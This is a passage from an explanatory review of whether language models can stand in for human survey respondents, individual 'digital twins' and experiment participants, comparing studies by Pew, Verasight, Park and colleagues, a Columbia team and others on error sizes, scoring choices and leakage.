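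The two models often err in opposite directions, but mixing GPT and Claude hardly changed the overall error when Verasight tried it in its own pipeline. Pew didn't test a mixture.

The choice of model is one of many a researcher has to make. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, lists such choices and shows that a very small number of them can dramatically change how well simulated answers match real ones. Many of the choices are defensible, so a researcher can't rule out the bad ones beforehand. If she has human answers, she can keep the setup that matches them best, but she should then test it on new questions, because the match may be partly luck.

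### Where Verasight's pipeline succeeds

THESEUS had an average error of 6.6 points over its 16 questions, about half of Pew's 12 points. The table shows some of the individual results. The "generic ballot" question asks which party's candidate people would vote for in their local congressional election.

| Question | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Generic ballot | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
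| High-skill immigration | 4.1 |
| Whether the Iran operation is a good use of taxpayers' money | 4.6 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Voting for a candidate from a new party | 10.1 |
| Tax cuts or social spending | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

To find out how large an error chance alone would produce, the researchers drew 100 random samples of 1,000 people from their survey data and measured how far each was from the full results. THESEUS's error was close to this level on the generic ballot and presidential approval, but well above it on most other questions.

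Morris and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely people's answers follow their politics. Party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in answers on Trump and the generic ballot, and a model has plenty of text from which to learn the connection. These facts are much less useful for predicting whether someone has heard about a raid in Venezuela or would consider a new party. The fairly low error on the question about Iran, a recent event, also fits this explanation, since Americans are divided by party on the war.

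Synthetic polls therefore work best on the questions that real polls already ask all the time. Outside politics, the results are worse. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) compared GPT-5.2's answers with those of 2,000 people in a Verasight survey, using questions submitted by other researchers. The average error over 52 single-answer questions was 14.5 points. It was 12.1 for politics and 23.4 for health care, where people's answers depend on experiences that a profile doesn't include. The pipeline was simpler than THESEUS, so part of the gap between 14.5 and 6.6 may come from the method rather than the topics.

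On questions that let people choose several answers, the synthetic responses matched people's so poorly that Morris and Leff left these questions out of the average. One asked which animals people thought they could defeat in an unarmed fight, with options including a rat, a gorilla and a velociraptor. Across all such questions, GPT-5.2 never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people had picked.

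Verasight also tested which changes to THESEUS helped. Having the model reason through each profile before answering cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7, and the direct national estimate in step 5 helped on difficult questions. Adding current news to the prompt made most answers worse, because the model treated the news as an instruction about how each person should answer, and the simulated people became too similar.

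### Why a larger synthetic sample doesn't help

In an ordinary poll, asking more people makes the result more accurate. If half of the public supports a policy, the typical chance error (the standard error) in a random sample of n people is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

This is 2.2 points for 500 people and 0.7 points for 5,000. Simulated respondents also produce chance error, because the computer draws their profiles at random. But they have a second kind of error too, which comes from the model. If a model overestimates support for the policy by 6 points among every kind of person, a larger sample repeats the same mistake more often. The typical total error combines the two:

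√(model error² + chance error²)

If the model error is 6 points, the total error is √(36 + 5) = 6.4 points with 500 simulated people and √(36 + 0.5) = 6.0 points with 5,000. No sample size can bring the total below 6 points.

When Verasight increased its synthetic sample from 500 to 5,000 respondents, the average error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7, and the errors within party groups stayed at about 11 points. The larger sample cost about ten times as much to run.

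A large sample can make a synthetic poll look more accurate than it is. A synthetic poll of 100,000 would have a chance error of about 0.2 points, so if a company published the usual margin of error, its result would look almost exact even if it was 12 points wrong.

Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 of the remaining 6.6 points of error to the imputed political views, which missed the real distributions by that much, and the other 3.0 to GPT-5.4. This split is rough because errors from two sources can partly cancel. If the two errors were independent and combined as in the formula above, GPT-5.4's part would be about 5.5 points. On either estimate, improving the profiles alone wouldn't make the simulation as accurate as a real poll.

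### Why the two polls disagree about Trump's approval

Pew's doubles missed Trump's approval by 12 points in April, and THESEUS missed it by 2.1. Part of this gap comes from how the errors were calculated. Pew's figure is the error on one answer, "approve", while Verasight's figure for THESEUS is the average error across "approve", "disapprove" and "don't know". If a simulation had 12 points too many people approving, 12 too few disapproving and the right number answering "don't know", its error would be 12 points by Pew's method and 8 by Verasight's.

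The human results also cover different periods. Pew compared its doubles with people surveyed in one week, while Verasight's human figures pool ten surveys from May 2025 to March 2026. Trump's approval was mostly higher in that period than in April 2026, and Pew's four readings from June 2025 to January 2026 average 39%. Compared with that average, Pew's doubles would be 7 points too high instead of 12, and about 5 points off by Verasight's method.

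The choice of model may explain some of the rest. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists presidential approval among the questions on which at least one of the two models Pew tested came within 5 points on average. Claude overestimated approval by 9 points in that January survey, so the closer model was presumably GPT-5.1. Verasight used a later GPT model.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. But Pew's is the harder test, because it checks whether a simulation reflects a change in opinion. Among Republicans, real approval fell from 84% in early 2025 to 72% in January 2026 and 69% in April. The doubles' approval was 88% both times, and their overall approval of 46% was close to the real 47% from the start of Trump's term. Pollsters track a president's approval to detect declines like this, and Verasight's pooled average couldn't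 show whether THESEUS would have detected it.

### Too united or too divided

The studies also found different errors within parties. Pew's doubles agreed with their own party too much, while Verasight's simulated Democrats and Republicans were both too close to an even split. THESEUS was off by an average of 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans, about twice its error for the whole population. Errors within parties can cancel in the total. If a country has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and 90% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats approve of the president, a simulation that put those figures at 75% and 25% would still get the overall approval of 50% exactly right.

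The studies probably disagree partly because they collected answers differently. Each of Pew's doubles gave a single answer. If seven in ten Republicans with similar profiles approve of something, a model that usually gives the most likely answer will have nearly all of them approve. Verasight's first study, which asked for the most likely answer, also exaggerated some groups' views. It had 85% of Black respondents disapproving of Trump, compared with 70% in the real survey. Asking for the probability of each answer avoids this problem but can understate a group's views, because a model might give a loyal Republican only a 75% chance of approving when the real figure is 95%.

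Caution alone doesn't explain Verasight's result. Morris and colleagues found that THESEUS didn't flatten the views of Black people, young people or college graduates, who also lean strongly towards one side. The census records give each simulated person's race, age and education, but the pipeline predicts party, ideology and past vote with separate models, so it may create too many Republicans who voted for the Democrat. If 20% of the simulated Republicans had a Democrat's other views, and 90% of real Republicans and 10% of real Democrats approved of the president, approval among simulated Republicans would be 74% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%).

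A researcher could separate these explanations by giving both kinds of prompt to the same doubles, with their real party and votes. Until someone does, it would be unwise to correct a synthetic poll by assuming that its party groups are always too extreme or always too moderate.

### A test that nobody could have read about

A model may appear to predict public opinion when it is reproducing published polls. Forecasting an election helps with this problem because the result doesn't exist yet and doesn't come from a survey. Verasight therefore froze its forecasts for 14 US Senate races five weeks before the November 2026 elections. It created 1,000 simulated voters per state, adjusted the population to match the 2024 election results and Pew's figures for party membership, and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimate how likely each voter was to vote for either party.

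| | Synthetic forecast | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The 8.3 points are not directly comparable with THESEUS's 6.6. The 8.3 is a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, and it is an error on the margin, which is about twice the error on each party's share. If a forecast gives two parties 50% each and the result is 52% to 48%, the forecast is off by 2 points on each share but 4 points on the margin. The 8.3 points therefore correspond to an error of about 4 points on each party's share.

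The synthetic forecast was worse than the polls, but not by much, and one extra correct winner out of 14 could easily be luck. Much of the difference comes from the synthetic forecast's stronger lean towards Republicans. With each method's average lean removed, the typical error would be about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecast and 5.1 for the polls. These results use preliminary returns from November 5, two days after the election.

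Polls taken closer to the election can do better than averages from five weeks before. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compares five pollsters' final surveys in up to six close Senate races. The average error on the margin ranged from 2.1 points for The New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. Every miss of more than 5 points underestimated the Democrats, so the real polls shared the synthetic forecast's bias. The comparison is rough because these are simple averages for late polls in a few races. Still, the gap between the best and worst pollster was larger than the gap between the simulation and the polling average.

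Elections are also a favourable case for simulation, because party explains so much of the vote. The simulated voters were least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, whose votes are harder to predict from party or voting history.

### Who is doing the testing

Most of these studies come from organisations that survey people for a living. Verasight sells access to its panel, and its reports on synthetic samples end by inviting readers to contact the company. Pew has a policy against simulating public opinion, which Deane summarises as "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys" (*How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, 2026). A pollster that expects simulation to fail may put less effort into making it work.

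Verasight tried to build the strongest pipeline it could, published its full prompts and reported where it succeeded. It also froze its Senate forecasts, so it could not adjust them in either direction after the result. Pew tested more than one version of its doubles on the January survey before running the other two surveys. The results are useful evidence about the methods these pollsters used, but a specialist company might do better with a different method.

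Companies that sell simulated research have an interest in showing that it works. According to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, one of them, Aaru, recently reached a valuation of $1 billion, and the news site Axios used Aaru's findings to report that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. Silver Bulletin isn't neutral either, since it is known for its analysis of polls.

*Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, by Marlar and Ritter, describes a partnership between Gallup and Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers. Starting in autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's US panel gave in-depth interviews, which the partners used along with ordinary survey answers to create simulated respondents. Marlar and Ritter report that for the whole population, the simulated answers were close enough to the real ones "to warrant continued exploration", especially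 on topics close to those in the interviews. They give no error figures, so their result can't be compared with Pew's 12 points or Verasight's 6.6. Gallup promised to publish its results, but doesn't appear to have done so by November 2026.

Gallup has ruled out using simulated answers in its published estimates of public opinion. It sees more promise in using them to test survey questions before asking people, and to explore how hard-to-reach groups might respond. It also plans to measure how quickly simulated respondents become outdated without updates, a weakness Pew found when real Republicans changed their minds about Trump but their simulated counterparts didn't.

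## Can a model predict what one particular person will say?

Simile, which makes simulated respondents with Gallup, grew out of a Stanford study of digital twins. The twins predicted people's answers to a major survey 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. A team based mostly at Columbia University then made twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, and found them barely more accurate than a model that had no information about the person. The two studies asked different kinds of questions and scored the answers differently. The difference in scoring alone can change whether the same twin appears good or useless.

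### From an interview to a twin

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project. The script began with the person's life story and moved on to subjects such as policing, and a model chose follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words.

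The software makes a twin without training the model. It puts the person's whole transcript into the prompt, tells the model to imitate them, and adds a survey question with its possible answers. One model can therefore answer as all 1,052 people.

The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their lives and opinions since 1972. They took a personality test and played games for money, then repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. The twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, chose the person's exact answer to 68.85% of the survey questions. People repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time, so the twins matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own. Twins that had only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% on the same measure.

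In 2026, Park and colleagues revised the study, using Claude Opus 5.5 and removing 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions. They estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and clues to the answer for about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. For the other half, the model has to rely on what similar people tend to say.

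A cheaper method uses questionnaires. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning and economic choices, which took each person about two and a half hours spread over several weeks. The researchers held out 88 of the questions, some from classic experiments on judgment and others about whether the person would buy a product at a given price. Each participant's "twin" was a language model whose prompt listed that person's other questions and answers as plain text, and it had to answer the missing 88. The participants later answered the same 88 questions a second time.

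These twins, which used GPT-4.1-mini, had an accuracy of 72%. People's consistency with themselves was 82%, so the relative accuracy was 88%. But this accuracy isn't the share of answers that the twins got exactly right, as it was in Park's study. For questions with a scale, it is

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. A near miss gets most of the credit, so even random guessing scored 59%. The researchers tried about a dozen combinations of prompt format, model and extra training, and all scored between 68% and 72%.

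### What dividing by the ceiling does

As the data-centre example showed, dividing by the ceiling also raises the scores of methods that use no information about the person. On the Twin-2K-500 questions, it raises the score for random guessing from 59% to 72%. The twins cover about 56% of the distance between random guessing and people's own consistency, which is much less impressive than their adjusted score of 88%.

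The revised version of Park's study includes a stricter baseline, which gives everyone the most common answer to each question. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the first.

| Method | Exact matches on the General Social Survey | Divided by people's consistency | Distance covered from the most common answer to people's consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
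| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The twins with only demographics are 76% as accurate as people, which is only about one point better than a method that treats everyone the same. The interviews and survey answers add information about individuals, and combining them adds more. Neither helped with the games for money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' choices in these games were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the group's average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21.

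Three of the authors co-founded Simile and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study, collected the data and did the first analysis before founding the company, but made the revisions afterwards. The interviews aren't public, so outside researchers can't rebuild the twins to check the result.

### The Columbia mega-study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used the public Twin-2K-500 data instead. The researchers invited the participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. They registered the studies and their 164 outcomes in advance, so they couldn't choose the outcomes that suited their conclusion. The outcomes included how willing a person was to share a particular article and what they thought of companies that use algorithms to hire. Other studies covered privacy, luxury goods, fairness and creativity. Many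 of the questions were new, so the model couldn't have seen their results in training.

GPT-4.1 answered each question as each participant, with one of three amounts of personal information in the prompt. The table uses the accuracy formula from Twin-2K-500. The correlation measures how closely the differences between the twins match the differences between the people.

| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
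|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins were not significantly more accurate than the twins with only demographics, and were only 0.014 more accurate than the model with no personal information. Most of the improvement over random answers therefore comes from the model's general knowledge of how people answer, and very little from the 500 answers.

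The correlations show a clearer benefit from personal information, but they are low. Peng and colleagues compare a correlation of 0.20 to the one between height and intelligence. The model with no personal information has a correlation above 0 because some participants saw different versions of a question, and its answers differed between versions. The twins' average answer differed significantly from the people's on 105 of the 164 outcomes. Across all 164, the average difference was about a third of a standard deviation.

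The researchers tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the Twin-2K-500 data. GPT-4.1 with the randomness turned off did best, with a correlation of 0.232. Some of the difficulty lies in the questions. Even a conventional statistical model, trained separately on up to 650 people's real answers to each question, had a correlation below 0.29.

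### Why the same twins can look good and bad

Park's original study reported much higher correlations, 0.78 for personality and 0.66 for the games. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated these across questions for each person, while their own correlations are across people for each question. An invented example shows how much this matters. Dana, Eric and Fay rate three statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), and so do their twins.

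| Statement | Dana | Her twin | Eric | His twin | Fay | Her twin | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My friends matter to me | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| My work is interesting | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| I enjoy traffic jams | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Correlation across questions** | 0.90 | | 0.90 | | 0.96 | | |

Every twin is off by exactly one point on every question, so the accuracy is 83%. The correlation across questions is at least 0.90 for each person, because the people and the twins all value their friends and dislike traffic jams. But the twins are useless for telling the three people apart. Eric finds his work the most interesting and Dana the least, while the twins rank Fay first and the other two equal.

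A program that gave all three people the same answers, 6 for friends, 4 for work and 2 for traffic, would have an accuracy of 89% and correlations across questions of 0.94, 0.94 and 1. It would do better than the twins on both measures without any information about Dana, Eric or Fay. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), a study of personality, likewise warns that low average error is not evidence of individualized behaviour, since many of the models it tested stayed close to what people score in general. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only to a limited extent.

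Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds of correlation for the same twins. They made the twins from the Twin-2K-500 data with six models, including several from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and accuracy was again 68% to 72%. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across questions were medium to large. The choice of calculation therefore explains a good part of the disagreement between Park's original correlations and the Columbia ones.

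In the revised version of Park's study, the correlation across people reaches 0.64 on General Social Survey questions with ordered answers, over three times the Columbia figure. The studies used different models, but the difference in questions probably matters more. The General Social Survey questions cover settled matters such as religion and family, which come up in a life story, and some of the simulated people were also given the real person's answers to other questions from the same survey. The Columbia questions were about specific new situations, and a personality test reveals little about whether someone would share a particular article.

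Predictions can also improve with little change in accuracy. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographics might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point per person, but only the full twins show which of the two feels less in control. On the actual survey question, using full twins raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

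### Predicting answers on a different topic

A twin is most useful if it can answer questions on subjects that the person never discussed. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. Three open models were given each person's demographics and answers to 28 questions, and predicted the answers to 14 others. The prompt also included the share of the public that had chosen each answer. About 600 people had complete enough answers for each prediction.

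| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 46.6% |
| Statistical model with demographics only | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B (OpenAI) | 51.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | 52.1% |
| Statistical model trained on other respondents' answers | 58.3% |

The best language model was 5.5 points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. The last statistical model did better because it learned from about 960 other respondents how answers to the 28 questions relate to answers to the 14. A pollster can do this only after asking people both sets. The study had no second interview, so it can't show how close 52% or 58% is to the human ceiling. Ku and colleagues conclude that the predictions are too inaccurate to replace surveys but could help researchers pilot questions.

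Accuracy varied greatly by subject. The language models averaged 67% on which party would do most for welfare, but only 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. Part of this gap comes from the second question's 11-point scale, since exact matches are harder to get on a longer scale. But the trained statistical model got 56% on the same question. The researchers considered whether safety training made the language models evasive on such a sensitive subject. Removing that training raised Gemma's score from 12% to 18.5% but lowered gpt-oss's from 28% to 19%, so safety training can't be the whole explanation.

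The kind of information in the prompt seems to matter more than the amount. Zhang and Ma had twins take a 44-question personality test with seven different sets of background information. Twins given only the information most closely related to personality did nearly as well as twins given everything, while twins given only demographics did worse. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well. In Park's revised study, deleting 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Even so, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which makes twins from socio-economic survey data, describes every twin as "by design a lossy representation" of the person, because no set of inputs captures everything.

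### Does a twin's score mean the same thing as a person's?

Psychologists rarely measure a trait with a single question. For openness, they ask several questions about imagination, art and new ideas and combine the answers. This works because people's answers to these questions tend to correlate in a stable way, and some questions are more closely tied to the trait than others.

Zhang and Ma checked whether the questions went together in the same way for twins as for people. On the 44-question test, the twins' answers often formed roughly the expected five groups, one for each personality trait. But in every comparison between people and twins, more than half of the questions differed significantly in how strongly they were tied to their trait. A person and a twin could therefore have the same openness score for different reasons. A researcher who finds that twins are on average more open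 than people can't be sure whether the trait differs or the test works differently on them. On a second personality test, with data from the Covid-19 pandemic, fewer than half of the questions differed.

Zhang and Ma also used the pandemic data to check whether twins' answers change with the date. People had answered the same kinds of questions in 16 rounds from April 2020 to January 2021. Telling the model the date and describing the state of the pandemic hardly changed its accuracy, which stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% for one of DeepSeek's models. The models usually recognized the date when asked about it, but it barely affected their answers as the person. Similarly, Pew found that its doubles missed the fall in Republican approval of Trump.

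### Which people and which uses

In the mega-study, twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) shows a similar pattern for groups. The average error of its doubles was 11.9 points for college graduates and 13.6 points for people who hadn't gone beyond high school.

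Better information about each person narrows some of these gaps. In Park's revised study, the accuracy gap between the best-predicted and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 points for twins given only demographics and 2.7 points for twins given interviews and survey answers. For political groups, the gap fell from 7.9 points to 5.2. These groups also differ by 5.2 points in how consistently they repeat their own answers. For religious attendance, the gap grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

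The evidence best supports using twins to estimate settled attitudes when the prompt contains closely related information. A research panel could use them to guess how members would have answered a question left out of a long survey, then check a sample of the guesses. Twins can also help sort people, but how well depends on the correlation across people. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.64 means that a person whose twin scores in the top half is really in the top half about 72% of the time. With the mega-study's correlation of 0.20, that falls to about 56%, compared with 50% by chance. Whether twins respond to experimental treatments as people do is a separate question.

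Zhang and Ma think twins are hardest to defend for studying small differences between questions, how much people vary, or opinions that depend on the moment. Cost also matters, since Park's participants each received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys. Park and colleagues therefore recommend collecting such detailed material only when researchers will use it for many purposes, and using it only for related subjects. They say an interview about fashion, for example, wouldn't justify predictions about exercise.

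None of these studies shows enough to justify using a model for decisions about one individual. Peng and colleagues mention twins that could negotiate or date on a person's behalf. Such a twin would have to predict that person's choices, and in the games played for money, where choices had consequences, Park's twins did no better than the group average.

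## Can simulated participants reproduce experiments and market tests?

In an experiment, a researcher randomly assigns people to two groups, gives one group a treatment and compares the results. As the data-centre example showed, a simulation can miss both groups' answers by the same amount in the same direction and still get the effect right.

### When errors don't cancel

Suppose a health ministry tests a leaflet about flu vaccination. Without the leaflet, 50% of people say they would get the vaccine, and with it 54% do. The effect in a simulation is

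simulated effect = real effect + (error with the leaflet − error without it)

If the real figures are 50% without the leaflet and 54% with it, a simulation that is 1 point too high on the first and 5 points too high on the second gives 51% and 59%. Both figures are close to the real ones, but the simulated effect is 8 points, twice the real 4.

The error can differ between the groups because a model may infer more from the treatment than the researcher intended. For example, if one group sees a shampoo for $4 and the other sees it for $12, the model might answer as a richer customer when the price is $12. Toubia and colleagues cite earlier work by Gui and Toubia on how hard it is to tell a model what to assume about everything the prompt leaves out. Random assignment keeps two groups of real people alike, but nothing keeps the details that a model fills in the same for both groups.

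A model that always returns the most likely answer can also exaggerate an effect. If 48% of people with a certain profile would accept the vaccine without the leaflet and 52% with it, the model answers no for all of them without the leaflet and yes for all of them with it. This turns an effect of 4 percentage points into one of 100.

### Right order, wrong size

The best-known test of simulated experiments is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of similar samples of people who had seen the same materials, and calculated the effects from those answers. The correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85, at least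 as high as for human forecasters.

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models to forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecasts and real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. For the combined forecasts of 119 experts, it was 0.87.

A correlation doesn't change if you double every prediction, so it can't show whether the predicted effects are the right size. Hewitt and Ashokkumar's team published a later version in *Nature* in 2026. According to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, the effects GPT-4 predicted in that version were about twice as large as the real ones. Suppose three leaflets raise vaccination by 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, and a simulation predicts 2, 6 and 10. The correlation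 is perfect and the best leaflet ranks first, but the predictions are off by 3 points on average, the same error as a forecast that no leaflet has any effect.

This matters when researchers use a simulation to plan a real experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 8 points, the ministry needs about 610 people in each group. If the real effect is 4 points, it needs about 2,450 per group, and an experiment with 610 per group would detect the effect less than a third of the time. The ministry could halve the predictions before choosing a sample size, but it would need results from similar human experiments to know that half is the right correction.

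Some researchers therefore propose using simulations only to rank treatments. Hullman and colleagues warn that these rankings are coarser than they look, and that measuring how coarse requires repeated comparison with human data in the same field. They also suggest simulating published experiments to decide which are most worth repeating with people. The *Nature* study found that averaging model predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. It also tested a harmful use of ranking, in which GPT-4 identifies the social media posts most likely to reduce people's willingness to get a Covid vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts might still rank existing ones.

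### Repeating classic experiments

In the largest attempt to reproduce published psychology experiments with simulated participants, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 experiments with GPT-4. *The AI interviewer* reports that they reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, such as a leaflet persuading parents more than other people. To reproduce this one, a simulation has to predict four averages (parents and others, with and without the leaflet) with errors that cancel out. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-4 also tended to produce larger effects than people did, and sometimes produced significant effects where the original study had found none.

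The Columbia twins did worse. Toubia and colleagues ran classic experiments on more than 2,000 people, who showed 10 of the 11 expected differences between randomly assigned groups. The twins reproduced 6 of those 10. They also reproduced two of five further effects, which appear when the same person answers several questions or makes a single choice.

Many of the failures came on questions where people depart from the textbook answer and the twins didn't. One question described a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that kills 5%. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins. In another experiment, people saw a high or low number before estimating how many African countries belong to the United Nations. People's estimates usually shift towards the number they saw, but 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54, which left little room for the number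 to affect their estimates. But the twins did reproduce the framing effect, in which people take more risks when a choice describes losses rather than gains.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, tested newer models on 12 classic studies. They scored only the 45 hypotheses that had support from later human research. Ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the part of the participants, with four kinds of prompt that ranged from no description of the person to a full backstory. For a simple yes-or-no hypothesis, the main score is

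agreement = p_h × p_s + (1 − p_h) × (1 − p_s)

where p_h is the probability that the effect exists given the human data, and p_s is the same probability given the simulated data. If the human data make an effect 95% likely and the simulated data make it 20% likely, the score is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.23. Simulated data that leave the question open, with p_s at 0.5, always score 0.5. The 40 combinations of model and prompt averaged between 0.36 and 0.59 across the studies. Many hypotheses also specify a direction, and for those the score of an uninformative simulation is lower, at about a third. The models therefore did somewhat better than nothing, but far from well.

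The models did even worse on the size of effects. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the score expected from unrelated numbers, the best combination scored 0.29. Adding detail to the prompt didn't reliably help. A backstory raised Gemini 3 Flash's agreement from 0.50 to 0.67 on studies of individual thinking but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 on games between players.

The human results are an imperfect standard here. The original framing experiment found an effect of 1.05, but a later analysis of many such studies put it at 0.31 on a similar scale, so a simulation that disagrees with the original result may be closer to the truth. The models in this test were also mostly small or cheap. Model size made a clear difference in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which covers nine laboratory experiments on business operations. Alibaba's Qwen model with 72 billion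 parameters reproduced seven of the nine, while the version with 7 billion reproduced three.

### When the answer is in the training data

As with published polls, a model whose training data includes an experiment's results can recall them instead of predicting them. This is called leakage, and classic experiments are especially prone to it because thousands of textbooks and articles describe them. Reproducing the framing effect is therefore weak evidence that a model could predict the effect of a new leaflet.

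*BioStudyBench* (2026), a test that uses recent biomedical studies, cites evidence that models still use later knowledge when it is relevant, and recall results they have memorised, even when told to ignore what they know. Researchers can instead use results that weren't public when the developer collected the training data. Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 for the unpublished experiments in their collection, so leakage doesn't explain GPT-4's performance.

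In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) used only studies whose results first appeared in 2026. A model reads the plan that researchers registered before their study and forecasts the size of each effect directly, without simulating participants. GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result, which is a little under 3 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly.

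Many real effects are small, so a forecast of no effect is often close too. The table compares the average squared error on these 21 papers.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

Some of Astra's remaining error comes from chance in the studies themselves, which no forecaster could predict. Vivalt also found that Astra exaggerated effects much less than GPT-4's simulations, which overstated them twofold. A line fitted through Astra's forecasts and the reported effects had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean that the effects grow as fast as the forecasts. The improvement could come from better models or from asking for the effect directly rather than simulating participants. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same experiments with the same model.

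Leakage is still possible in this design, because researchers present findings at conferences and in blog posts before a paper appears. Vivalt excluded studies with earlier public results, and models did recognise some of them. She also inspected papers whose forecasts were suspiciously exact. A few badly forecast papers account for much of the average error, so removing one leaked paper would barely change it. The results apply to studies with detailed plans, mostly randomised trials. Longer plans were associated with more accurate forecasts, so a manager with a two-line idea for a bonus scheme should expect a less accurate forecast.

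### Choosing a simulation by its realism

A team without a real experiment to check against may choose the simulation whose answers look most like people's, but that simulation may still get treatment effects wrong. Li and Ji tested this approach on the climate experiment in 62 countries, using GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Their predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, compared with 23 to 24 for two standard statistical models trained on people's real answers. But the language models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the statistical models.

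The researchers then chose between prompts using only answers from people who had received no treatment, as a team would have to in practice. The most realistic prompt, which gave the model examples of answers from similar respondents, made the estimated effects worse in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For climate-friendly action, Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that had the model reason through a theory of environmental values improved the estimates in eight of the nine combinations, but choosing by realism wouldn't have consistently selected it. All three models are old and small, so these error sizes may not hold for current ones. The selection method is still flawed, because answers from untreated people contain no information about the treatment's effect.

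### Models trained on experiments

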